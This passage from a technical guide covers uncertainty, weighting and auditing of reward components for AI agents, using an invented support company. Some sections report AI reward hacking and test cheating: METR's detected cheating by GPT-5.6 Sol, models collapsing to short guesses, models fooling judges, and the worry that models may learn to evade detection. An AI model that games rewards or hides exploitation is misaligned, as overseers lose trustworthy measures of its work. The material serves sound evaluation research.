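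All four changes that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems or similar faults. The tests weren't designed to check any of this, so the criterion was too narrow. One of the four also got the core function wrong, so the tests didn't reliably measure even what they were designed to check. METR roughly estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while people took an average of 1.3 hours to do the original tasks from scratch.

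METR (2026) ran a larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of these. Treating 68% as the best achievable score, METR found that the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

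The adjustment relies on only 47 human-written changes, so the interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%, but this uncertainty alone means the score could be anywhere from about 42% to 63%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check, it found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only 1 of 27 problems. But OpenAI's audits showed that a project's tests can be too strict. If wrong rejections are more common than METR found, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

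METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Effects that no component measures

A reward that only checks answers gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average (0.1) than admitting ignorance. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares how often models leave factual questions unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had further reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%), but its accuracy was modest on the questions that only R1 attempted.

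Among models based on Qwen2.5-32B, the number of unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63 after reinforcement learning, but accuracy on shared questions did not improve. A version trained only to imitate worked answers left 76 unanswered, so the reward isn't the only possible cause. Tu and colleagues say that such side effects are neither inevitable nor unique to this kind of training.

A support agent could develop the same habit. Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers water damage, and the agent guesses that it does. The ticket closes quickly, and a rater who doesn't have the warranty terms gives the confident reply a 5. The customer may discover the mistake a year later, after the 90-day outcome is final.

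### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

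| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the other estimates because it doesn't account for the choice of scoring rule. None of the rules measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks properly, and counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for this estimate. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

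METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

The invented company should decide how to treat such cases before it sees the results. Suppose its new version resolves 700 of 1,000 test tickets, but reviewers find that it broke the test's rules in 60 of them. Its resolution rate is 64% if those cases count as failures, 68% if the company leaves them out and 70% if they count as successes. The record should include all three rates.

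### Recording what has no interval

For errors it can't quantify, the company can keep a named list. Each entry states the evidence, the likely direction of the bias, and a separate check that doesn't rely on the same instrument. These entries are invented:

| Name | Evidence | Likely direction | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late identity check | Judge accepted 11 of 12 late checks in an audit | Policy score too high, increasingly so during training | Program compares the times of the check and the account change |
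| Former partner passes the check | Two complaints | Policy score overstates account security | Security team investigates all account changes that customers dispute |
| Personal data in notes | One contractor's report | Harm missing from every component | Monthly search of the notes for dates of birth |
| Confident guesses | Published results for other models; none for this agent | Quality too high | Specialist checks the facts in 100 replies per version |
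| Customer gives up | Raters' impression | Resolution rate too high; effect on the comparison unknown | Phone calls to 100 customers per version |

An error's direction matters even when its size is unknown, because if every listed error favours the new version, the measured gain is probably too large. The company can also calculate how large an error would have to be to cancel the gain. For example, if the new version resolves 4 points more tickets, the gain disappears if the share of customers who give up is also 4 points higher. If about 10% of customers give up, 100 calls per version would measure that difference only to within about 8 points, so the entry would have to stay on the list.

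Separate checks can reveal losses that the reward misses. In *GRACE-DS*, Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) scored agents' work during data-science tasks but kept the final test data hidden. When two different prompts told the agents to maximise the reward, it rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050 and 0.039. The researchers only prompted these agents, so the study doesn't show what training on the reward would do.

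A separate check can have the same weaknesses as the training judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as their reference. This is one reason to verify the order of the identity check with timestamps instead of a second language model.

Finding no exploitation is weak evidence that none occurred if the agent may have learned to hide it. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but would worry if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. An entry that reads "none found" should therefore state how many episodes people examined and what they could inspect.

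## How uncertainty should change the weights

The invented company now has estimates for five of its six components. Only serious breaches have none.

| Component (invented example) | Source | Latest estimate | 95% interval | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved tickets | Logs, with a follow-up of missing cases | 83.2% | ± 0.8 points | Customers who give up without writing again |
| Quality | Human ratings, corrected for fluent prose | 3.6 out of 5 | ± 0.23 | Confident answers that raters can't check |
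| Policy steps followed | Model judge, corrected with 250 human labels | 77.1% of episodes | ± 4.0 points | The policy lets a former partner into the account |
| Handling time | Logs | New version 3 minutes faster | ± 0.2 minutes | The customer's own time outside the conversation |
| Serious breaches | Sampled human review | None yet | None yet | Personal data in the ticket notes |
| Customers still active after 90 days | Account records, delayed | 80% (3,000 matured tickets, new version) | ± 1.4 points | Mistakes that customers discover later |

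To train the agent, the company has to combine the reward components into one number, and it seems sensible to give the noisier ones less weight. The intervals in the table aren't enough to determine how much less. They are in different units and describe averages over many tickets, while training scores one episode at a time. They also cover different errors. The quality interval, for example, includes uncertainty about fluency but not about how lenient the particular raters were.

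### Estimating total value from noisy scores

Suppose the company wants to know how valuable a single episode was. It decides how much one unit of each component is worth. If these value weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the components' true values are t₁, t₂ and so on, the total value is a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + …. The company only has the measured values, which are the true values plus random errors, so it looks for weights b that bring the weighted sum of the measured values as close as possible to the total value.

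Let T be the covariance matrix of the true values, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere, and let E be the same matrix for the errors. If every value is a deviation from its average and the errors don't depend on the true values, the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the total value is

aᵀTa − 2bᵀTa + bᵀ(T + E)b

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to b is zero, which gives (T + E)b = Ta, or

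b = (T + E)⁻¹Ta

With one component, b is the value weight times the reliability, or a × T/(T + E). Reliability was 0.64 for the quality ratings and 0.998 for handling time, so the company would count a measured quality point at 64% of its value and a measured minute at almost full value. Because reliability multiplies the value weight, quality still gets more than three times the weight of handling time if a typical difference in quality is worth five times as much as a typical difference in handling time.

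Breeders have used this formula for decades. H. Fairfield Smith derived it for plants in *A Discriminant Function for Plant Selection* (1936), and L. N. Hazel applied it to livestock in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes* (1943). A breeder wants the animals with the best genes but can only measure traits such as body weight, which also depend on feed and luck. Breeders call the weighted sum of the measured traits a selection index.

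Here is an invented example with two components. Their true values each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the company values them equally, so both value weights are 1. The error variances are 0.25 and 1, and the errors are independent. The formula then gives two equations:

1.25b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 1.5

0.5b₁ + 2b₂ = 1.5

The solution is b₁ = 1.0 and b₂ = 0.5. The precise component's weight is higher than its reliability of 0.8 because it also carries information about the true value of the noisy component.

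A more familiar rule weights each measurement by one divided by its error variance, which here gives 4 to 1. That is correct when both components measure the same quantity, as when two raters score the same reply for quality. The less the true values have in common, the less the company should shift weight away from the noisy component:

| Correlation of the true values | Best weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
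| 0 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 (same quantity) | 1.33 and 0.33 | 4 to 1 |

The exact choice of weights often makes only a small difference. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the best weights explain 75% of the variance in total value, the inverse-variance weights 72%, and equal weights 71%.

### Why an index can mislead training

The formula can give weight to a component that has no value in itself. Suppose the company in the same example cares only about the noisy component. The best weights are then 0.44 for the noisy component and 0.22 for the precise one, which gets weight because a high score on it suggests a high true value on the noisy one. These weights work for episodes that have already happened, but an agent in training can learn to raise the precise component alone, and the correlation that justified its weight then disappears. The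 log-ins that predicted customer retention failed in this way.

Training can also go wrong when the company values both components. Suppose the agent finds a way to raise the precise component by 1 unit while lowering the noisy one by 1.5. With value weights of 1 and 1, the total value falls by 0.5. With index weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the discount on the noisy component reduces the penalty for lowering it to 0.75, so the reward rises by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and training reinforces the change.

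The main argument for leaving the value weights alone in training is that they reflect what the company wants, and random errors average out over many episodes. The random error in the index has a variance of 0.25 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.5 per episode, compared with 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for the value weights. The company can get the same reduction by averaging over two and a half times as many episodes, which costs money but doesn't change the goal. More ratings per episode would also help. If the company can't afford either, a modest discount may be a reasonable compromise, provided the record shows both the value weight and the weight used in training.

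The index is the better choice when the behaviour is already fixed and the company must judge it from little data, for example when it picks the best of eight finished drafts. When the company compares two versions, only the errors in the averages matter, so the discount should shrink as the trial grows, as it did for the proxies for 90-day retention. If both error variances in the example were a hundred times smaller, the best weights would be 1.00 and 0.99. Serious breaches serve as a limit, so they need no weight in the comparison.

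Systematic errors don't enter E, so they don't lower a component's weight.

### Strong incentives next to a poorly measured task

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom study a similar problem, in which an employer pays a worker according to measured performance on several tasks. The worker dislikes risky pay, and putting more effort into one task makes effort on the others harder. If the employer measures one task poorly, strong incentives on the other tasks draw effort away from it. The employer should therefore weaken the incentives even on tasks that it measures well. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead them to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

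In their model, the best pay rates are

β = (I + rCΣ)⁻¹B

where B is the value of effort on each task, Σ the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, r the worker's aversion to risk, C a matrix of how effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that task and the others, and I the identity matrix.

Suppose effort on each of two tasks is worth 1 per unit, and r is 1. Each unit of effort on a task raises the cost of the next unit by 1 on the same task and by 0.5 on the other. If the employer measures both tasks perfectly, both pay rates should be 1. If the error variance for one task rises to 4, its pay rate should fall to 0.2, and the rate for the other task, which is still measured perfectly, should fall to 0.6.

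Training usually maximises the average reward, so the agent is risk-neutral and r is zero. This removes Σ from the formula, and both rates return to 1 however noisy the measures are. Under this model, noise is therefore no reason to give a component less weight in training, except that it slows learning.

The result does apply when the company has no measure at all for one task, so that task's rate must be zero. With the same competition between tasks, a rate of β on the measured task raises effort on it by 1.33β and lowers effort on the other by 0.67β. The net benefit is 0.67β, the added cost is 0.67β², and the difference is largest at β = 0.5. The company should therefore halve the incentive on the measured task, even if it measures that task perfectly and the agent is indifferent to risk.

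A language model doesn't find work unpleasant, but its tasks can still compete. A reply that closes the ticket sooner leaves less room for instructions that would save the customer time later. The company measures handling time almost perfectly but doesn't measure the customer's time at all, so it should reduce the weight on handling time. If the two goals didn't compete, the best rate would still be 1. The company can check whether they compete by timing a few dozen customers before and after training.

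### When one reward is easier to earn

The weights can fail even if every component is accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove this for a simple model with a main reward, such as a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward, such as a short one. The agent chooses between three actions, one of which earns nothing. With one set of numbers from the paper, the other two have these chances of success:

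| Action | Main reward | Auxiliary reward | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the main reward | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |
| Aims at the auxiliary reward | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |

The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, never gives less for an extra success, and gives more for one success than for none. If the auxiliary reward is easier to earn, average training under any such rule ends with the agent almost always aiming at it. In the paper's calculation, the agent starts out choosing the main task 45% of the time and the auxiliary one 5% of the time. It chooses the main task more often at first, but eventually almost always chooses the auxiliary one.

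Equal weights describe the wrong goal here, so this result alone could be an argument for better value weights, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 often failed in the experiments too. If the company values the main reward nine times as much as the other reward, the action that aims at the main reward is worth 0.83 on average, and the other action is worth only 0.19.

Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They report the model's pass@4, the share of problems it solved in at least one of four attempts.

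| Reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

A nine-token answer is just a guess in the required format. Some guesses are right, so the model still scores above its starting point, but it no longer works out the answer.

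The weight of 0.1 gives so little protection because the common training scheme subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the weight when no other component varies. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight attempts are wrong, and only one is short. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are one 0.1 and seven zeros, and the short attempt gets a value of 2.65 after this calculation. With a weight of 0.5, it also gets 2.65. On hard problems, the model is therefore trained to be brief as strongly as it would be with a larger weight.

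A weight that is safe for one model can fail for another. In a second test, the auxiliary reward went to any answer below zero, to imitate a flaw in a grader. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary reward, Qwen3-4B scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 it scored with the correctness reward alone. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.040, compared with 0.481 for correctness alone, and nearly all its answers were negative. Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights up to 0.5 on the smaller model, and lower weights only delayed the collapse.

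Their remedy is to make the main reward a gate:

reward = main × (1 + λ × auxiliary)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct short answer 1. The partial credit for a correct long answer seems to matter, because a stricter rule that rewarded only answers that were both correct and short gave a pass@4 of 0.219, no better than equal weights. The gate also worked when the researchers rewarded programs for being correct and fast. Pass@4 was 0.595 with the gate, 0.593 with correctness alone, and 0.350 with equal weights. Programs produced with the gate ran about 11% faster than those produced with correctness alone.

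To choose the main component, Li and colleagues briefly train a copy of the model on each component separately and pick the one that changes the model least. They reason that training on an exploitable reward leads the model to behave in ways it otherwise almost never would. The method picked correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. They also assume that there is one main component. The invented company can choose its main component without this test because it already knows that a fast reply is worthless if the problem remains.

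Measurement error matters most in the choice of gate. If the company gave credit for speed only when the model judge found every policy step, 30% of bad episodes would get full speed credit because of the judge's false accepts, and 5% of good ones would get none because of its false rejects. If the company gated on resolved tickets instead, a customer who gave up quickly would earn the agent credit for both resolution and speed. The company could combine the two conditions, but it would still need the phone calls to customers who never wrote again.

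### Methods that adjust the weights automatically

Several papers from 2026 change the weight of a reward during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduce a reward when its measurement is uncertain. Other methods first normalize each component separately by subtracting the group average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) modifies this step. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the weights as training progresses.

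| Method | Formula or rule | Reported result | If a measure is confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Multiply by signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance) | More accurate reward predictions; no results from training an agent | It keeps its influence |
| Singha | Value/(1 + λ × uncertainty) | Visits to harmful "trap" squares fell from 4,289.5 to 274 | It keeps its influence |
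| Normalising each component | (Score − group average)/group standard deviation, then add | pass@4 of 0.217 in the brevity test, compared with 0.634 for correctness alone | It keeps its influence |
| Jiang and colleagues | Normalise, then weight by the group standard deviation | Accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 39.0% for adding the raw rewards | It keeps its influence |
| Yuan and colleagues | More weight for components that lag, fluctuate or stop improving | Accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights | It loses weight if its scores are high, whether or not they are right |

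Pan and colleagues use the reliability from the one-component formula as their factor, calculating it separately for each response. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they treat a wide range as noise. In their illustration, a padded answer gets a spurious score of 20 while a good, brief one gets 8. Because the group average is 9, ordinary training would reinforce the padded answer and discourage the good one. If the model's range for the padded answer is wide, the factor makes that answer's influence very small.

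The researchers claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test how well the reward model predicts scores on the half of cases where it is most certain. On those cases, across three datasets, it explains 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points more of the variance than the best alternative. The researchers leave tests in actual training to future work, and warn that the ranges may fail once training produces unfamiliar responses.

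The printed formula for the noise also appears to contain a mistake. It divides the full width of the range by 1.64 but should divide the half-width if errors are normally distributed, so the noise variance comes out four times too large. For the invented company's quality ratings, the noise variance would be 1.44 instead of 0.36. That exceeds the total variance of 1.00, so the estimated signal would be close to zero and the ratings would lose almost all influence.

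Singha measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several value estimates and between simulated human raters. In the test, an agent moves around a grid where trap squares earn reward but do harm. One of the three simulated raters is designed to score the traps erratically, so disagreement reveals where they are. The method assumes that a reward's expected error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. A reward that is wrong even though the estimates and raters agree violates this assumption. In one grid, the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, which means the agent did less harm but still achieved nothing useful.

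The invented company has errors of this kind. Its judge accepts 92% of late identity checks, and its raters all overrate fluent prose. Neither error causes much disagreement, so neither would trigger a discount. But the discount would penalise the polite refusal that five raters scored 2 and five scored 5. Its mean score is 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.58. With λ = 1 and Singha's weight of 0.5 for disagreement between raters, the discounted score is 3.5/1.79 = 1.96. A reply that all ten raters scored 2 would keep its score of 2 and rank higher.

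The division also has the wrong effect on penalties: it shrinks them when reviewers are less certain, although the company would probably want more caution in such cases. For example, a 10-point penalty for a suspected breach falls to 5 when the uncertainty term is 1. Singha's guarantee that the score never becomes negative applies only when the original value isn't negative.

Normalising each component has a different problem, because it gives small differences the same influence as large ones. Suppose eight replies to a ticket take the same time, but the log records slightly different times because its random error has a standard deviation of 0.4 minutes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these errors into a signal as strong as a real difference in quality. A better rule would first subtract the known error variance from the group's variance, as Pan and colleagues try to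 do, and ignore the component if nothing is left.

Jiang and colleagues' method gives reward components the same relative weights as adding the raw rewards. It multiplies each component's normalised score by the standard deviation, but that score is the difference from the average divided by the standard deviation, so the multiplication restores the original difference. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as giving more weight to components with a larger spread, which they interpret as a stronger learning signal. If it did that, extra measurement noise would increase a component's weight. The method does change the size of each update, which becomes smaller when the components disagree. This presumably explains the improvement in accuracy from 39.0% to 42.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 1 point, and training on accuracy alone did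 better still, though it broke the length limit much more often.

Their results also depended heavily on the details of normalisation. Normalising each component and adding the results gave an accuracy of 38.8%. Then normalising again across the whole batch gave 13.4%, well below the untrained model's 25.8%.

Yuan and colleagues observed the same kind of collapse as Li and colleagues. With equal weights for accuracy, format and length, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. Their adaptive weights raised final accuracy above that of the untrained model, but format compliance fell from 94.4% to 70.2%, and the simple average of the three components was 66.8, compared with 75.4 under fixed weights. The method is therefore an improvement only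 if accuracy matters more than the other two components, and a gate would make that priority explicit. The method also gives more weight to components whose scores fluctuate, so random measurement error can increase a component's weight.

### Testing whether the weights decide the result

Since no formula can supply the value weights, the company should test how much its conclusions depend on them. Tsymbalov and colleagues did this for their data-science agents. Before comparing any agents, they set the weights at 0.55 for predictive performance, 0.30 for the code and 0.15 for the plan. They then ran 120 episodes with each of 15 sets of weights, including equal weights and sets with only one component. Final quality ranged from 0.496 to 0.550 with the other sets, compared with 0.521 with the original one, and every interval for the difference included zero.

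The weights may still matter. Swapping the weights for performance and code changed quality by 0.005, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.049, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The agents also weren't training on the reward. In the tests by Li and colleagues, where models did train on it, the choice of weights sometimes determined whether the result was 0.616 or 0.041.

Tsymbalov and colleagues also recalculated the rewards of 3,360 finished episodes with each set of weights. The average within-task rank correlation between the process reward and final quality was 0.176 with the original weights and ranged from 0.050 to 0.239 across all the sets. Rescoring takes little compute, but it only shows how the weights change the ranking of behaviour that has already occurred. The company needs short training runs with at least two sets of weights to see how the weights change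 the behaviour itself.

The company can start with the rescoring. Suppose it measures the new version's gain on each component in standard deviations across earlier versions, and its managers agree on the value weights in the table below, which leaves out serious breaches.

| Component (invented example) | Weight | Gain | Contribution | Total if the weight doubles | Total without the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
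| Resolved tickets | 0.30 | +0.5 | +0.150 | +0.295 | −0.005 |
| Quality | 0.30 | −0.4 | −0.120 | +0.025 | +0.265 |
| Policy steps followed | 0.15 | +0.3 | +0.045 | +0.190 | +0.100 |
| Handling time | 0.05 | +1.0 | +0.050 | +0.195 | +0.095 |
| Customers still active after 90 days | 0.20 | +0.1 | +0.020 | +0.165 | +0.125 |

The contributions total +0.145 in favour of the new version. The last two columns leave the other weights unchanged, since only the sign of the total matters. Doubling any one weight doesn't change the sign. With the other weights fixed, the managers would have to raise the weight for quality from 0.30 to more than 0.66 for the current version to come out ahead.

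Discounting quality by the reliability of a single rating, 0.50, would raise the total to +0.205. The new version would look better only because the component on which it does worse is hard to measure. The discount would also use the wrong reliability, because the comparison uses averages over many ratings, which are much more reliable than a single rating.

The total falls slightly below zero without the resolved-tickets component, or if the gain in resolved tickets isn't real, for example because more customers of the new version give up and never write again. Checking on the customers who stopped writing might reverse the decision, whereas the managers could argue about the weights for a long time without settling it.

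## Where to spend audits

An audit checks a component against a more trusted source on selected cases. At the invented company, the expert panel might re-rate tickets that ordinary raters have scored, or an analyst might compare the model judge's verdicts with the server records. Each check costs far more than the measurement it tests, so the company can audit only a small share of its episodes.

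Audits can narrow an interval when the company already knows its sources of error, and they can also find errors that nobody has thought of. To narrow an interval, the company should label the cases that contribute most to its width, but an unknown error could be in any case.

### What limits the judge's score

The company estimated that its agent follows every policy step in 77% of episodes, using 2,000 judged episodes and 250 human labels. With the judge's false-reject rate rounded to 5%, the correction formula gives an interval of ±5.9 points (the observed 8 rejections in 150 gave ±6.0). The variance has three sources:

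| Source of uncertainty (invented example) | Share of variance | Interval if the company doubles the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 judged episodes | 21% | ±5.6 |
| 100 labels on truly bad episodes | 29% | ±5.4 |
| 150 labels on truly good episodes | 49% | ±5.1 |

Doubling all 250 labels would narrow the interval to ±4.6, a bigger improvement than doubling the judged episodes, but it would also cost much more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgement and $0.01 or less for a model's. At those prices, doubling the labels costs $1,250 and doubling the judged episodes costs at most $20.

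An extra dollar spent on one source reduces its variance by roughly that variance divided by what the company already spends on it. The labels account for 79% of the variance and cost $1,250, while the judged episodes account for 21% and cost $20. An extra dollar spent on judging more episodes therefore reduces the variance about 17 times as much as an extra dollar spent on labels.

This advantage shrinks as the company buys more judgements. The split is best when the labels' share of the spending equals their share of the variance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calls this the square root law. For the same $1,270, the company could buy 238 labels and 7,800 judgements, which would give an interval of ±5.5. Narrowing the interval much further requires a larger budget, and most of the extra money should go to labels.

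### Weight, spread and cost

The same reasoning works across components. Suppose component k has weight w in the total score, one audit of it costs c, and the corrections from single audited cases have a standard deviation of s. With n audits, the component adds w²s²/n to the variance of the total. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

n is proportional to w × s / √c

Without the cost term, this is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The spreads and prices below are invented, and the spreads use the same units as the gains in the previous section. Customer retention is omitted because an audit cannot shorten the 90-day wait.

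| Component (invented example) | Weight | Spread | Cost of one audit | w × s / √c | Audits for $4,810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved tickets | 0.30 | 1.0 | $9 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Quality | 0.30 | 2.0 | $25 | 0.12 | 120 |
| Policy steps followed | 0.15 | 2.0 | $9 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Handling time | 0.05 | 0.2 | $1 | 0.01 | 10 |

If the company instead split the money equally among the four components, the standard error of the total would be 36% larger, mainly because it would buy only 48 quality audits and about 1,200 almost useless checks of handling time.

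Neyman allocation also applies to groups of cases within one component, with each group's share of all cases as its weight. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Auditing equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because it put too many audits into small groups. Auditing in proportion to group size gave 2.46, and Neyman allocation gave 2.41. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8.

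Neyman allocation therefore improved only slightly on proportional allocation in this test, even though it used the true spreads. Auditors don't know these in advance and have to estimate them from a pilot, for which Choi and colleagues take ten cases per group. Pooling the pilot with the later cases can bias the result, because the pilot's outcome determines how many later cases there are. Choi and colleagues avoid this by treating the pilot cases as known and estimating the rest of the group from the later sample alone.

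Other methods have larger reported gains. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to estimate where the spread is large, and saves 15% to 28% of expert labels compared with uniform sampling. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the rule to several judges with different prices and error variances, which the method estimates as it runs. A company that allocates audits in proportion to group size probably already has most of the benefit of these methods.

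### Choosing calibration labels

Lee and colleagues apply the idea to the labels that measure a judge's two error rates. Their procedure starts with a pilot of about ten truly bad and ten truly good cases. It then aims for

bad cases / good cases = (1/raw rate − 1) × √(false-accept rate / false-reject rate)

For the invented judge, this ratio is 0.25 × √6 = 0.61, or 95 bad and 155 good cases out of 250. The company's 100 and 150 were already close. The split doesn't need to be precise, since an even 125 and 125 would only widen the interval from ±5.9 to ±6.0. A small pilot may not give a precise ratio anyway, because a sample of ten good cases will contain no false rejects about 60% of the time.

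Finding the bad episodes is harder, because nobody knows which ones are bad before labelling them. At a true rate of 77%, the company would have to label about 430 random episodes to find 100 bad ones. Labelling only the episodes that the judge failed wouldn't work, because none of those are false accepts, so the estimated false-accept rate would be zero.

### When a judge saves human labels

Even if its judgements are free, a judge whose errors the company corrects this way must be quite accurate to save any labels. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge whose two error rates are equal must be right at least 85% of the time when the true rate is 50%, 88% when it is 77%, and 96% when it is 95%. Judges are therefore least likely to save labels on agents that are already good.

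A judge also has to save more in human labels than it costs to run. Choi and colleagues calculate the price per label at which a judge breaks even. For the six pairs of models in which a judge saved any labels, these prices were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At $5 per label, five of the six would save money. The invented judge saves practically no labels under this correction, so it would make the audit more expensive at any realistic label price.

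A random sample and a better estimator change the answer. With 250 random labels, PPI++ gave an interval of ±4.0, and the company would need about 425 labels to match that without a judge. This saving of about 40% may be near the practical limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no correction method can save more than half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

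### What an audit is worth

Narrowing an interval is only worthwhile if it could change a decision. Suppose the company expects a launch to gain 2 units, with normally distributed uncertainty (standard deviation 4), and not launching gains 0. Without more information, it should launch.

The launch has a 31% chance of losing value, and the average loss in those cases is about 2.6 units. Someone who knew the true effect would cancel the launch in those cases and save 0.31 × 2.6, or about 0.8 units on average. No audit can be worth more than this for the launch decision. If a unit is worth $10,000, the limit is about $8,000.

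Real audits are worth less than perfect knowledge because they have errors. If the audit's estimate has a standard deviation of 4, the company would combine it with its earlier estimate and cancel the launch only after a clearly bad result. That audit is worth about 0.4 units. If the expected gain were 10 units instead of 2, even perfect knowledge would be worth less than 0.01 units, because the company would almost certainly launch anyway.

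An audit's value also depends on what the company can do with the result. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) tested this in a simulated financial market that switches between hidden states. An investor who always knew the state but could only switch between two fixed portfolios gained 0.07 ± 0.08 in risk-adjusted return over the best fixed mix. With a separate portfolio for each state, the gain was 0.28 ± 0.08. Likewise, an audit that shows where the new version fails is worth more if the company can launch that version for some kinds of ticket and keep the current one for the rest.

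These calculations all require the company to put a number on its uncertainty. It has no such number for an error that isn't on its list, so the allocation formulas assign no audits to that error.

### Why the judge's doubts are a poor guide

Auditing the episodes on which the judge has the lowest confidence seems efficient, since it is probably wrong more often there. For example, a judge might have low confidence on 200 of 2,000 episodes and get 60 of them wrong (30%), and have high confidence on the other 1,800 and get 90 wrong (5%).

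If the company audits all 200 unsure episodes and no others, it finds an error rate of 30%, which is much too high for the whole set. If it assumes that the other verdicts are right, it gets 3%, which is too low. The true rate is 7.5%, and 60% of the errors are in the episodes that nobody examined. From the audit alone, the company can conclude only that between 3% and 93% of all the verdicts are wrong. If the judge accepts the late identity checks with confidence, they would be among the unexamined episodes.

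*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how much an automatic scorer's measured accuracy can depend on which cases are checked. In one test condition, the scorer's positive verdicts were right 66.7% of the time on 81 hard cases, but 95.8% of the time (23 of 24) in a representative audit. In another, the figures were 63.3% and 96.6% (28 of 29). The intervals are wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, warn more generally that a selection based on automatic judgements can inherit the judge's bias.

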